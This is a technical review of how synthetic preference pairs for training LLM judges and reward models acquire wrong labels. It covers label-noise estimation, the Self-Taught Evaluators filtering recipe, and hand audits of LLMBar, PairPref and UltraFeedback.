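# Wrong labels in synthetic preference pairs, and how much of them judge training can absorb

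## How preference pairs get labels without human annotators, and how the labels go wrong

Developers of language models often need to know which of two answers to the same prompt is better, both to compare models and to train them. People can decide this, but models now make many of these decisions. A judge is a language model that compares or scores answers, usually after writing out its reasoning. A reward model gives a single answer a numerical score without writing out any reasoning. Developers train both on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two answers, one marked as better.

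In older datasets, a person compared the answers and labeled the better one. Many recent judges train on constructed labels instead. A program or a model produces one answer in a way that should make it worse, and the other answer is automatically labeled as better. These labels cost little and are usually right, but sometimes the supposedly worse answer is as good as the other one or better, and the judge then trains on a wrong label.

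### What a model learns from a pair

*RMBoost* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual training rule for reward models. The model assigns a score r(x, y) to answer y for prompt x. Its probability that answer A beats answer B is σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the model's probability that the answer marked better wins. The difference between the two scores is the reward margin.

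When the model scores one answer 2 points above the other and the label agrees, the model gives that label a probability of 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the model ranks the answers correctly but the label is wrong, the same 2-point gap gives a loss of 2.13, and the gradient on the scores is about seven times as large. Wrong labels therefore have the strongest effect on pairs the model already ranks correctly. They also distort pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the model prefers the answer labeled better, because it measures agreement with the labels whether or not they are correct.

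A judge has to learn to write out its reasoning as well as choose a response, but a preference pair contains no reasoning to copy. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) uses rejection sampling to supply it. The current model writes several judgments of a pair, the developers discard those whose verdict contradicts the label, and the model trains on one of the rest. Other developers use the label as a reward in reinforcement learning. Both methods use the label to decide which reasoning is good.

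### Why developers construct pairs, and how

An obvious reason to use synthetic labels is that they cost less. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of a human-labelled pair at about $1.30, estimated from what an earlier crowdwork project paid, and that of a synthetic pair at one to two cents. A second model produced the synthetic labels by comparing finished answers, with 32 verdicts per pair. This judging accounted for $1,053 of the $1,068 spent on some 105,000 helpfulness pairs. Constructed labels avoid that expense, unless the pairs are then filtered. Wang and colleagues add that hard tasks such as coding need expert annotators, and that human comparisons of old models' answers become outdated as models improve.

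A model that compares two finished answers has to weigh several qualities at once and often picks the wrong one. Shen and colleagues argue that a model is more reliable when it is told to improve or spoil an answer, so fixing the label beforehand should produce fewer errors than asking for it afterwards.

Synthetic pairs are still one of several sources of training data for judges. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues, 2026) tabulates fourteen open judges. One is listed as trained on human votes, about half imitate GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and two learn from synthetic pairs.

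The main constructions are these:

- Answering an altered instruction. Wang and colleagues have a model write a request that is close to the original but different in meaning, and then answer the new request well. That answer serves as the worse answer to the original.
- Inserting an error. A program or a model damages a good answer. KC (2026), in *BabelJudge*, a small benchmark for testing judges, does this by rule: the program cuts the last sentences, shuffles them, changes numbers, deletes names or pads the text with repeats.
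- Contrasting prompts. A model answers the same request under two opposed instructions, for instance to be helpful and to be unhelpful, and the instruction decides the label.
- Pairing a correct with an incorrect final answer. Where a problem has a known solution, developers sample many attempts and set one that reaches it against one that does not. Wang and colleagues did this with GSM8K, a collection of mathematical word problems.

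Every recipe depends on an assumption about the quality gap between the two answers. For inserted errors, KC states that the label holds "provided the perturbation strictly degrades quality". This condition can fail. A rule that changes digits does nothing to an answer without digits, shuffling a list of unrelated tips barely harms it, and cutting the last sentence of a rambling answer may improve it. For mathematical problems, the label reliably identifies which final number is correct, but the preferred answer may reach that number through faulty working, while the rejected answer may be well reasoned until a mistake in the last line.

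Suppose a model is asked to "Name three rivers that flow through Germany" and answers "the Rhine, the Elbe and the Seine", which is wrong because the Seine is in France. The request is then altered to "Which three German rivers should a visitor know?", and the answer to that is "the Rhine, the Elbe and the Danube". The method labels the first answer as better because it responds to the original request, so the label is backwards. This happens because the alteration hardly changed what a good answer looks like and the first answer contained a mistake. If the first answer had named the Weser instead of the Seine, both answers would have been fine and the label would have had no basis.

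Some developers check for such failures. Zangooei and colleagues rewrite an answer to flip whether it meets a single criterion, then have a separate model judge the pair twice, swapping the order of the answers. They keep the pair only if both verdicts support the intended label, and they retry rewrites that fail. The published counts of training examples imply that 489 of 578 items (85%) passed for factual correctness, compared with 99% for whether a text reads as machine-written. The checking model sometimes rejects correct labels and accepts wrong ones, so the 15% that failed is not the rate of wrong labels. The gap between the two criteria does suggest that an answer's factual correctness is harder to flip on demand than its style.

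### Kinds of wrong label

A reversed pair is one whose answer marked worse is actually better, as with the Seine. An ambiguous pair is one in which neither answer is clearly better, or in which nobody can clearly identify the intended flaw, as with the Weser. If someone checks 100 pairs and finds 5 reversed and 10 ambiguous, the noise rate (the share of pairs whose label is wrong) is 5% or 15%, depending on whether ambiguous pairs count. Reversed pairs push a judge towards preferring worse answers, while ambiguous pairs push it towards a firm preference where none is warranted, perhaps for some incidental feature the recipe left behind.

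Ambiguity is common even in human data. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people had compared each pair. Annotators disagreed about the winner, by more than a slight preference, in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In a sample of these disagreements that the researchers sorted by cause, more than three quarters involved things like length, technical level or an unclear request. Factual or other errors in the answers played a part in 14% and 24% of them, respectively. Most of the disagreements therefore arose because people wanted different things, and more careful annotation would not have produced one right label.

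Wrong labels can be random, with every pair equally likely to be affected, or systematic, concentrated in pairs that share a feature such as length or difficulty. Errors in constructed labels seem likely to be mostly systematic, because their causes are more common in some pairs than in others. An ordinary answer is more often wrong when the question is hard, and the old answer is more likely to still satisfy an altered instruction when the original request was broad. *RankJudge* (2026), which describes a generator of synthetic test pairs for judges, reports the one hand check considered here, which also found wrong and ambiguous labels concentrated among the hardest pairs. The distinction matters for training because errors on close pairs do more damage than the same number scattered at random.

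### Human annotators as a yardstick

The natural way to find the noise rate is to audit a sample of labels by having people compare the answers themselves, but human judgments are also uncertain. The best-known figures concern HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of some 160,000 human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that Anthropic researchers agreed with the crowdworkers' choices about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

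That number rests on about 320 pairs, so its sampling error is roughly five points either way. Bai and colleagues also suspected that these pairs were a poor subsample, since their own preference model did worse on them too. The crowdworkers followed their own sense of what "helpful" means. Nobody expected them to check facts, and they often preferred answers with web links that did not work.

A later study, *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), found even lower agreement. It recruited 50 people online and gave each of them 20 pairs from the HH-RLHF test set, and their choices matched the existing labels 56.1% of the time. The participants were newcomers judging short answers, and the experiment was designed to test whether people notice when someone swaps their choice afterwards. The result is therefore weak evidence about trained annotators, but it is a reason for caution about casual ones.

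If all disagreement between two people came from error, we could work out each person's error rate from how often they agree. Two people who each independently pick the wrong answer with probability h agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is (1 − h)² + h². Agreement of 63% then corresponds to an h of about one in four, and 56.1% to about one in three. Given what Zhang and colleagues found about differences of taste, these values are better read as upper limits on the error rate than as estimates of it.

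In other projects, agreement on labels varied with the task and the guidance annotators received. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), screened contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. For *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset about harmful answers, agreement in quality checks rose from 60–70% to 88–92% over two months, while annotators sent the research team questions almost daily. In the study by Banerjee and colleagues, two of the researchers labeled 50 comparisons per task and agreed on 80% for helpfulness but only 60% for summaries.

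People are not fully consistent with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 of their own comparisons after three days and chose the same side 68% of the time. This fell to 58.6% for pairs where they had first called one answer only slightly better. The sample is tiny and the study used personalised answers, where taste matters a lot, but it makes sense that choices between close pairs are less stable.

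The recipe for constructed pairs aims for a visible gap between the two answers, so these pairs should be easier to judge than those in HH-RLHF, where both answers often came from the same model. An auditor's error rate on constructed pairs could therefore be well below one in four, but someone has to measure it.

### Correcting an audit for annotator error

Suppose that every pair has one truly better answer, that a share ε of the labels is wrong, and that an auditor picks the worse answer with probability h whether or not the label is wrong. The auditor then contradicts the label in two situations. The label may be wrong and the auditor right, with probability ε(1 − h), or the label may be right and the auditor wrong, with probability (1 − ε)h. The rate of disagreement d is the sum of the two:

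d = ε(1 − h) + (1 − ε)h = h + ε(1 − 2h)

Solving for the noise rate gives

ε = (d − h) / (1 − 2h)

If the auditor objects to 14% of labels (d = 0.14) and misjudges 5% of them (h = 0.05), the noise rate is 0.09/0.90, or 0.10. In a thousand pairs, 100 labels are then wrong, and the auditor catches 95 of them. The auditor also objects to 45 of the 900 correct labels, so about a third of the 140 objections are mistaken.

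This is a special case of the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a standard way to estimate how common something is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) discusses it for model judges, with separate rates for the two kinds of mistake. The general form is also useful for audits, because auditors may well miss a wrong label more often than they reject a right one. If they catch 80% of wrong labels and accept 95% of right ones, the same d of 0.14 means a noise rate of 0.12.

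Two auditors who judge the same pairs separately can provide an estimate of h. An h of 0.05 corresponds to 90.5% agreement between them, about what the *BeaverTails* annotators reached at the end of their two months. Much lower agreement makes an audit nearly worthless. For a sample of 200 pairs with a true noise rate of 10%, an h of 0.05 gives an estimate that is good to about five points either way. With an h of 0.25, the value that the 63% agreement figure would suggest, the margin grows to about thirteen points, too wide to distinguish a 10% noise rate from a clean dataset.

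All this assumes that the auditor's mistakes are independent of the label's, and there are good reasons to doubt that. A fluent falsehood in the ordinary answer makes the label wrong and also deceives an auditor who does not check facts. If the auditor misses half of the 100 wrong labels in the earlier thousand pairs, while still objecting to 5% of the right ones, disagreement falls to 95 in a thousand. With h at 0.05, perhaps measured on easier pairs, the formula gives a noise rate of 5%, half the true rate. With h at the auditor's actual overall error rate, now 0.095, it gives zero.

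Auditors who share a blind spot can also make the same mistakes, and their agreement makes h look smaller than it is. An auditor who sees the label first, or knows how the pair was made, tends to accept the label. The model doesn't apply to ambiguous pairs, because neither answer is truly better. If auditors have to choose anyway and do so more or less at random, the audit will count about half of these pairs as wrongly labeled.

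## Self-Taught Evaluators: what sampling judgments removes and what it lets through

Self-Taught Evaluators, by Wang and colleagues at Meta, samples 15 judgments of each constructed pair and keeps the pair if at least one agrees with the label, with no auditing by hand. This rejection sampling is meant to supply reasoning, but it also filters wrong labels. How well it filters them depends largely on whether the judge makes the same mistake every time it judges a given pair.

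### The recipe

The prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with ChatGPT. Mixtral 8x22B, an open model from Mistral, sorted them into categories, and Wang and colleagues selected 20,582 from the reasoning category because they expected these to be hard. Mixtral then wrote an ordinary answer to each prompt. Given the prompt and that answer, it next wrote an altered prompt that was "highly relevant but not semantically identical", and answered the altered prompt as well as it could. Wang and colleagues also told Mixtral that this second answer, which they labeled worse, should be a poor response to the original prompt, but no step compared the two answers before they assigned the label.

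In each round of training, the current judge (Mixtral in the first round) writes 15 judgments of each pair at a temperature of 0.7, which makes its outputs vary. The developers pick at random one of the judgments that agree with the pair's label, and balance the data so that the better answer comes first as often as second. They then fine-tune Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on the selected judgments. Every round starts from this same model, so a round influences the next one only through the judgments its judge writes.

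### Results

On RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning, the seed model scored 75.4. The trained judge scored 83.9 after one round and 88.3 after five. Wang and colleagues also ran the procedure with labels from HelpSteer2, a dataset of answers rated by people. That judge scored 85.6 after its first round and 87.0 at its best. The constructed labels therefore did slightly better than HelpSteer2's human labels, though a conventional reward model trained on HelpSteer2 from the same Llama model scored 88.8.

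The judge's score rose from 58.9 to 84.2 on difficult chat questions but only from 78.5 to 81.0 on reasoning, even though every training prompt came from the reasoning category. The judge trained on HelpSteer2 reached 87.8 on reasoning. Reasoning may have improved less because an answer to an altered prompt usually fails by missing the point of the original, and a judge can learn to notice that without getting better at finding a faulty step in an argument.

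Agreement with people also rose from 65.5% to 71.0% on held-out HelpSteer2 pairs. On MT-Bench, which records human votes between pairs of answers, it rose only from 77.8% to 78.9%, and it was no higher after five rounds than after one.

Later tests of the judge were mixed too. *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* (Saha, Li and colleagues, 2025) counted a verdict as correct only if it held in both orders of the answers. On RM-Bench, which tests whether judges notice subtle errors and ignore style, the Self-Taught Evaluator scored 73.6, against 64.9 for an untrained Llama-3.1-70B. On JudgeBench, which has hard questions in areas such as mathematics and coding, it scored 48.3, slightly below the untrained model's 50.3. The paper's own judge, EvalPlanner, reused the WildChat pairs, added mathematical ones and scored 93.9 on RewardBench, surpassing the Self-Taught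 Evaluator's 2024 scores.

Wang and colleagues also tried asking a model for a bad answer to the original prompt. The judge trained on those answers scored 80.7 on RewardBench, compared with 83.8 for the one trained with altered prompts. An answer written to be bad is probably bad in obvious ways, so the judge learns little from rejecting it. With an altered prompt, the model tries to answer a slightly different question well, and the fluent result is harder to reject. But the similarity between the two questions also makes wrong labels more likely, as in the German rivers example.

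### No human check

Wang and colleagues describe no human check of the pairs. When Meta (2024) released the data and a later version of the judge, it presented "not using any human annotation in training data creation" as a strength and mentioned no audit either. The share of wrong labels is therefore unknown. The 13-point gain on RewardBench suggests that most labels were right, but it could occur with 2% wrong labels or with 10%.

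The paper's appendix shows one training example in full, and the pair is ambiguous. A user wants the "difference in percentage between 16200 and 12000". Both answers give 35%, using the same formula and almost the same sentences, but one calls the formula "Percentage Difference" and the other "Percentage Calculation". The selected judgment gives both answers full marks on four of five criteria. On the fifth, it gives them 4 and 3 points, and it rates the first answer better because its term is more specific. A reader could just as well prefer the other answer because it makes clear that the figure is an increase from 12,000 to 16,200.

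This example shows that a pair with almost no difference in quality can pass through the whole recipe and receive a confident verdict, though a single example can't show how common such pairs are.

### The filter in numbers

Suppose 10% of the labels are reversed, the rest are correct, and the judge picks the truly better answer in 80% of its judgments. A judgment agrees with a correct label when the judge is right, and with a reversed label when the judge is wrong.

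If every judgment is an independent draw, the rule drops a reversed pair only when all 15 judgments are right, which has a probability of 0.8¹⁵, or 3.5%. Out of 1,000 pairs, about 96 of the 100 reversed pairs and practically all of the 900 correct pairs go into training.

In general, if a filter keeps a share k_r of the reversed pairs and a share k_c of the correct ones, a noise rate of ε becomes

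ε′ = εk_r / (εk_r + (1 − ε)k_c)

With the numbers above, this is 0.0965/0.9965, or 9.7%. The filter has removed almost nothing.

Drawing more judgments per pair raises the noise rate under this rule, because each one gives the judge another chance to agree with a wrong label. With a single judgment per pair, the rule would keep 20% of reversed pairs and 80% of correct ones, and the noise rate would fall to 2.7%. With five judgments, it would be 7.0%. But a single judgment would also discard 180 of the 900 correct pairs, which is a good reason to draw more if the aim is to collect reasoning.

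The recipe counts a pair with one agreeing judgment out of 15 as much as a pair with 15, which discards information that would allow a much better filter. On average, 12 of the 15 judgments agree with a correct label and only 3 with a reversed one. Requiring a majority of at least 8 would keep 99.6% of the correct pairs and 0.4% of the reversed ones, leaving a noise rate of about 0.05%. Even training on every agreeing judgment, instead of one per pair, would help. Each correct pair would then supply on average four times as many judgments as a reversed one, so only 2.7% of the training judgments would support a wrong label.

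These results depend on the judge's mistakes being independent. Suppose instead that the judge always gives the same verdict on the same pair, and that it is wrong on a fixed fifth of pairs, spread evenly over reversed and correct ones. All fifteen judgments of a pair then agree, so both rules keep 20 of the 100 reversed pairs and 720 of the 900 correct ones. The noise rate is 2.7% under either rule, and a stricter voting threshold can't lower it.

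Ambiguous pairs pass the original rule even more easily than reversed ones. If the judge is equally likely to choose either of two equal answers, at least one of its 15 judgments will agree with the label in all but about one case in 33,000. Requiring a majority of the judgments to agree with the label would remove half of these pairs.

### Why real judges lie in between

Real judges repeat many of their mistakes and change their verdicts on some pairs. The HelpSteer2 results allow a rough estimate of how consistent the Self-Taught Evaluators judge is. After five rounds, it was right 71.0% of the time on average over the two response orders, but right in both orders on only 60.6% of pairs, so its verdict changed with the order on about 21% of pairs. A judge with the same accuracy and independent mistakes would have changed its verdict on 41% of pairs, and a judge with fixed mistakes on none,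 so this judge fell about halfway between. The estimate mixes random variation with the effect of order, and people's preferences in HelpSteer2 may be harder to predict than constructed labels.

Majority voting also suggests that the judge repeats many of its mistakes across samples. When Wang and colleagues took the most common of 32 verdicts, the RewardBench score was 88.7, only 0.4 points above the fifth-round judge's single verdict. (Their text attributes the vote to the third-round judge, whose single verdict scored 87.5.) If a judge that is right 88% of the time made independent mistakes, a vote among 32 verdicts would be right almost every time. The judge's usual verdict was therefore wrong on roughly a tenth of the test pairs, and more sampling would not correct it.

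Other judges show the same mixture. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran Gemini 2.5 Pro at temperature zero ten times on each of 5,000 comparisons from Arena-Hard, a benchmark of user prompts. The verdict changed at least once on only 12.5% of the comparisons. On those, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time, not far from the 50% expected of coin flips.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models each judge 29 pairs of closely matched answers 50 times at a temperature of 1.0. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the majority for their pair. But the rate varied between pairs. One model never changed its verdict on 8 pairs and the other never did on 10, while on 8 pairs each model went against its own majority more than a fifth of the time. The order of the answers varied between trials, so some of this instability comes from the models' sensitivity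 to order.

Suppose a judge with such a mixture is always right on 60% of pairs, always wrong on 10%, and right two times in three on the remaining 30%, which makes it right 80% of the time overall. If 10% of labels are reversed, keeping every pair where at least one judgment agrees with the label leaves a noise rate of 4.7%, and requiring a majority to agree leaves 1.6%. The majority rule is better here, but still far from the near-perfect filter that independent mistakes would allow.

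Requiring only one agreeing judgment makes the filter very sensitive to small inconsistencies in the judge. If the judge recognises a reversed pair correctly 95% of the time, the chance that at least one of 15 judgments agrees with the wrong label is 54%. Sampling temperature matters because it adds to this inconsistency. In a study of essay scoring, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) attributes between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeated scores, depending on the judge, to a sampling temperature of 0.7. The judges' average severity hardly changed at temperature zero, and in the study's words, repetition "sharpens a biased estimate".

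Banerjee and colleagues also note that consistency among their synthetic verdicts doesn't show that the majority verdict agrees with people. On average, 91.9% of the 32 verdicts on each helpfulness pair matched the majority for that pair, as did 88.1% of those on each summary pair.

### When the judge and the label share a mistake

We have assumed so far that the judge is as likely to err on reversed pairs as on correct ones. This is optimistic, because the fluent falsehood that made a label wrong can also mislead the judge, as it can a human auditor.

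Suppose the judge is right on 80% of all pairs and makes the same mistakes in every sample. If it is wrong on half of the reversed pairs, the filter keeps 50 reversed and 750 correct pairs out of 1,000, for a noise rate of about 6%. If it is wrong on every reversed pair, the filter keeps all 100 of them and 800 correct pairs. The noise rate then rises from 10% to 11%, because the filter removes only correct pairs.

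In the first round of the Meta recipe, Mixtral wrote both answers and judged them, so its answers and judgments seem likely to share mistakes. But the trained judge scored lower on RewardBench when Llama judged Mixtral's answers (80.0) than when Mixtral judged its own (83.9). This comparison doesn't measure how many wrong labels got through, and Mixtral may simply have written more useful judgments.

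Different models also share many mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compares nine judges on 1,000 classification items and finds that all nine were wrong on 51. If the judges made mistakes independently, the expected number would be less than one. By the study's estimate, the nine were worth about two independent judges. A panel can therefore catch some mistakes that one model repeats, but fewer than the same number of independent judges would.

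Answer order is another source of repeated mistakes. The finished Self-Taught Evaluator scored 91.1 on RewardBench when the better answer always came second and 85.5 when it always came first. If the judges that supplied the training judgments also favored the second answer, a pair with reversed labels was more likely to survive when the answer marked better came second. Judging each pair in both orders could catch some of these errors.

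### What a kept reversed pair teaches

A reward model trained on a reversed pair learns to rank the two answers the wrong way round, and a judge also learns an argument for that ranking. In the Meta recipe, the training loss covers the whole judgment, including the reasoning, and for a reversed pair the filter keeps only judgments that reach the wrong verdict.

In the earlier question about three rivers in Germany, the answer marked better includes the Seine, and the answer marked worse lists three correct rivers. A judgment that points out the error will normally choose the other answer, so the filter will discard it. The judgments that remain may overlook the error, claim that the Seine flows through Germany, or invent a fault with the Danube. Training on one of them could teach the judge to skip factual checks on other questions too.

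The damage may also carry over between rounds. A judge trained on a false argument about a pair is more likely to produce a similar one when it writes judgments for the next round. If the pairs stay the same, as the outline of the recipe implies, the judge could become more likely to argue for a wrong label each round. Wang and colleagues expected the training set to grow as the judge improved and found more correct judgments, but the set would also grow if the judge argued for wrong labels more often.

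A judge can choose the correct label for poor reasons. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, broke human explanations of preferences into separate reasons and measured how many of them a judge also gave. In one example, people preferred a set of advertisements because it named the product and kept to a limit of 100 characters. OpenAI's o3-mini chose the same set but gave none of the four human reasons. It praised the emojis and the text's description of itself as under 100 characters. The best of the 19 models tested gave about 40% of the human reasons on average. Training that rewarded only the verdict lowered this share, while a reward that also depended on the reasons raised it from 25% to 37%.

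*R-Align* (2026) describes a similar reward, which a judge receives only if its verdict matches the label and a second model approves its analysis. On a reversed pair, a good second model would reject the false arguments for the wrong label, so no judgment would be rewarded. This amounts to dropping the pair. But the second model checks the analysis against a reference, which constructed pairs lack. If a model writes the reference to fit the label, a wrong label will produce a wrong reference too.

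Some later recipes also use the rejected judgments. For each pair, Saha and colleagues sample five evaluation plans and eight judgments per plan, and drop the pair only if none of the judgments agrees with the label. They then apply direct preference optimization, which trains the judge to make judgments that agree with the label more likely relative to those that contradict it. When the label is reversed, the contradicting judgments are the ones that chose the better answer, so the training discourages sound reasoning as well as encouraging false reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which *J1* (2025) applies to 17,000 pairs of the same kind, carries the same risk.

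## LLMBar, PairPref and UltraFeedback: what checking by hand has found

The Self-Taught Evaluators paper describes no human check of its altered-instruction pairs. A year earlier, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) built pairs in much the same way for *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* and read every pair they kept. Their examples show how the method goes wrong, but not how often. A few later checks of other datasets give error rates, though not all of them concern pairs of answers.

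### Reading altered-instruction pairs

Zeng and colleagues built LLMBar, a benchmark of 419 pairs that tests whether a judge can tell which answer follows an instruction. In 319 of the pairs, a plain answer that follows the instruction is paired with a more polished one that doesn't. For 134 of these, the researchers took the most similar instruction in an existing dataset, excluding any above a similarity cap, and used its reference answer as the worse one. For another 92, GPT-4 altered the instruction, and ChatGPT's answer to the altered version served as the worse one. For 47, GPT-4 wrote deliberately unhelpful answers to the original instruction. The researchers made the other 46 pairs by hand.

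Four judges based on ChatGPT then compared the answers in each machine-made candidate in both orders, and Zeng and colleagues dropped a candidate if most of the eight verdicts agreed with its label. The remaining candidates were either hard for the judges or wrongly labeled. The researchers read them and corrected or discarded the bad ones.

Some altered instructions were too close to the original. The prompt required that a correct response to the new instruction not be a correct response to the old one. But GPT-4 turned a question about why people feel remorse over actions they see as immoral into one about why they feel guilt over behavior they believe is unethical. A good answer to either question also answers the other, so the difference between them gives no basis for a preference label.

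In other candidates, the answer marked better was wrong. One instruction asked for the surface area of a cube with side 4, which is 96. A small Llama model answered 144, and the construction marked this as better than an answer that explained how to calculate the surface area of any cube and gave the correct formula, 6s². The ChatGPT judges had not supported the label, with good reason. Zeng and colleagues changed 144 to 96 and kept the pair.

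Asking GPT-4 for an answer that looked correct but wasn't helpful also usually failed, because most of the answers were either correct or obviously wrong. When the answer is correct, the pair is ambiguous or its label is reversed.

Zeng and colleagues don't say how many candidates they dropped or changed, so LLMBar provides no rate of reversed or ambiguous pairs. Even if it did, the rate would not apply to the Self-Taught Evaluators data, because the ChatGPT filter removed many correctly labeled pairs before anyone read the rest.

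The remaining 100 pairs in LLMBar came from two older collections, including AlpacaFarm, whose labels record human preferences. Many pairs in those collections were ambiguous. For example, Zeng and colleagues discarded a pair whose instruction was to write a question with a yes-or-no answer. One answer asked whether someone had eaten lunch, the other asked whether they had attended a meeting, and AlpacaFarm's label favored the lunch question.

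### How far experts agreed on the inspected pairs

Zeng and colleagues tested the finished benchmark by giving the same 80 randomly drawn pairs to two of the paper's authors who had not helped curate it and didn't know the labels. Each picked the answer that better followed the instruction. They agreed on 18 of the 20 pairs from the older collections and 57 of the 60 from the adversarial set, or 75 pairs (94%) in all. AlpacaFarm's own annotators had agreed on only 66% of its pairs, so removing pairs without a clear winner probably raised agreement a great deal.

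If every pair has a better answer and the readers err independently, 94% agreement means that each reader is wrong about 3% of the time. But the five disagreements could also come from ambiguous pairs. Two people who choose at random between equal answers disagree half the time, so ten ambiguous pairs among the 80 would produce about five disagreements. The 94% also doesn't measure how often both readers rejected the label, since it only counts how often they agreed with each other.

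At least one published example is still debatable. The instruction is to make up a nickname. The answer marked better asks the user for an interesting fact first, and the other offers the nickname "Nickname". Zeng and colleagues argue that nobody would accept this as a genuine nickname. That is a fair point, but the second answer is the only one that does what the user asked.

The inspected labels also show why a model's disagreement with a label is weak evidence that the label is wrong. GPT-4, the strongest judge in the study, agreed with 93.5% of the labels on pairs from the older collections when asked only for a verdict. It agreed with only 64.2% on the pairs built from similar instructions in a dataset, although people had checked these labels. Better prompting raised this to 85.4%. If GPT-4 had been used as a filter with the simpler prompt, it would have rejected about a third of these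 pairs, most of which were presumably labeled correctly. Newer judges may do better, and these pairs had been selected to fool ChatGPT. The result is still relevant to altered-instruction recipes, because they are meant to produce the same kind of response, a fluent answer to the wrong question.

RewardBench's difficult chat questions include pairs from LLMBar, and the Self-Taught Evaluator improved most in that category. Part of that improvement may come from training on the same kind of pair.

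### PairPref: reversals after rewriting

*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026), a benchmark for assistants that remember what users like, includes a more detailed audit. Each item has a remembered preference, a request and two situations, and the preference should guide the answer in only one of them, so the items are not preference pairs in the usual sense. In one item, a user who will only drink single-origin coffee poured by hand asks what to order at a market. The preference applies when the user's wristband has plenty of credit, but not when it has only enough for the self-serve urn.

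GPT-5.5 wrote the situations to fit these roles, and the labels come from the roles. An item is reversed if the preference suits the situation marked unsuitable but not the one marked suitable.

Two annotators checked 200 items covering all 45 preferences in the benchmark. They didn't see the labels, judged each of the 400 situations separately, and could say they were uncertain. Both confirmed the original direction in 180 items and the opposite direction in 16. In the other four, they didn't both confirm either direction. Taken at face value, 8% of the items were reversed and 2% were ambiguous.

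However, Lu and colleagues had rewritten situations in 107 of the 200 items before the annotators saw them. All 16 reversals and all four unclear items were among these 107, and the annotators confirmed the original direction in the other 93. If reversals were unrelated to rewriting, the chance of all 16 falling among the rewritten items would be about one in 40,000.

Rewriting could have caused the reversals by changing what the situations meant. Or the researchers may have rewritten items that already looked doubtful, in which case the audit exposed labels that were wrong from the start. Lu and colleagues don't say which explanation is right, but their counts allow a partial answer.

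They rewrote 112 situations in 107 items. Each item has two situations, so they must have rewritten both in five items and one in each of the other 102. An item counts as reversed only if the annotators contradict the original label on both situations. So in at least 11 of the 16 reversed items, both annotators contradicted the label of a situation that still had its original wording.

Rewriting alone can't explain that. GPT-5.5 may have written a situation that was supposed to suit the preference but didn't, which left the item with no contrast. The researchers would then have rewritten the other situation to restore the contrast, but it ended up reversed. If so, the revision changed the material and the audit also exposed a wrong label.

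If the annotators were right, at least 11 of the 200 items (5.5%) originally had a wrong label on at least one situation. Nobody annotated the wording that Lu and colleagues replaced, so we can't tell whether those items were fully reversed or only lacked a contrast. Lu and colleagues warn that their audit rates describe the revised sample, not the 1,227 items used to test models. All 1,227 had passed an automated check in which DeepSeek V4 Flash assessed whether the situations supported the intended labels.

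The annotators also judged the candidate replies, which are closer to the answers in a preference pair. They agreed that the remembered preference applied in 183 of the situations marked suitable, but both accepted the reply written to follow it in only 157. So in at least 26 items where the preference applied, at least one annotator did not accept the reply. The annotators agreed with each other on 99% of judgments about whether a preference applied and 88% of judgments about replies, so it is evidently easier to confirm that a situation has the intended property than to confirm that an answer is good.

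### Value dilemmas: confirming a visible label

*Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favorable result. GPT-4o wrote everyday dilemmas with two to five options each and marked which of two opposed values, such as risk-taking and caution, each option expressed. Annotators reviewed a sample of 200 dilemmas, 25 per person with some overlap, and confirmed 98.29% of the option labels. Their agreement with one another was 97.23%.

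The remaining 1.7% combines reversed and ambiguous labels. The annotators also judged whether any option could express both values, but the paper reports only that nearly all options expressed just one.

Unlike PairPref's annotators, the annotators in this audit saw the label and had to say whether it was correct. Wu's experiment with HH-RLHF pairs illustrates how strongly such information can influence people. After participants had chosen an answer, a page sometimes showed them the other one, labelled as their choice, and asked them to justify it. They detected only 9% of 200 such swaps. The dilemma annotators were probably less suggestible, because they could see all the options, while Wu's participants saw only one answer on that page. Still, 98.29% is better read as an upper limit on what a blind audit would have confirmed.

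The task was also easier than judging quality, because you can often tell from an option's wording whether it is bold or cautious, and GPT-4o didn't have to make any option worse than another. Much of the difference from other audits could therefore be real.

Counting errors per option rather than per dilemma also makes the error rate look smaller. If 1.7% of labels are wrong and the errors are independent, a dilemma with three options has about a 5% chance of containing at least one wrong label.

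### UltraFeedback: a bug and a change of scoring

UltraFeedback is a widely used open dataset whose labels come from GPT-4's ratings. GPT-4 rated several answers to each prompt for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following, and also gave each answer an overall score with a written critique. Developers can make preference pairs by marking a highly rated answer as better than a lower-rated one.

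Argilla, which makes data annotation tools, found a serious error in UltraFeedback's overall scores. Its staff sorted the preferred answers by score and noticed that some of the top ones were poor. Some answers with harsh critiques had a score of 10, the maximum. The staff identified hundreds of such cases, reported the bug to the dataset's maintainers and later traced the problem to about 2,000 examples.

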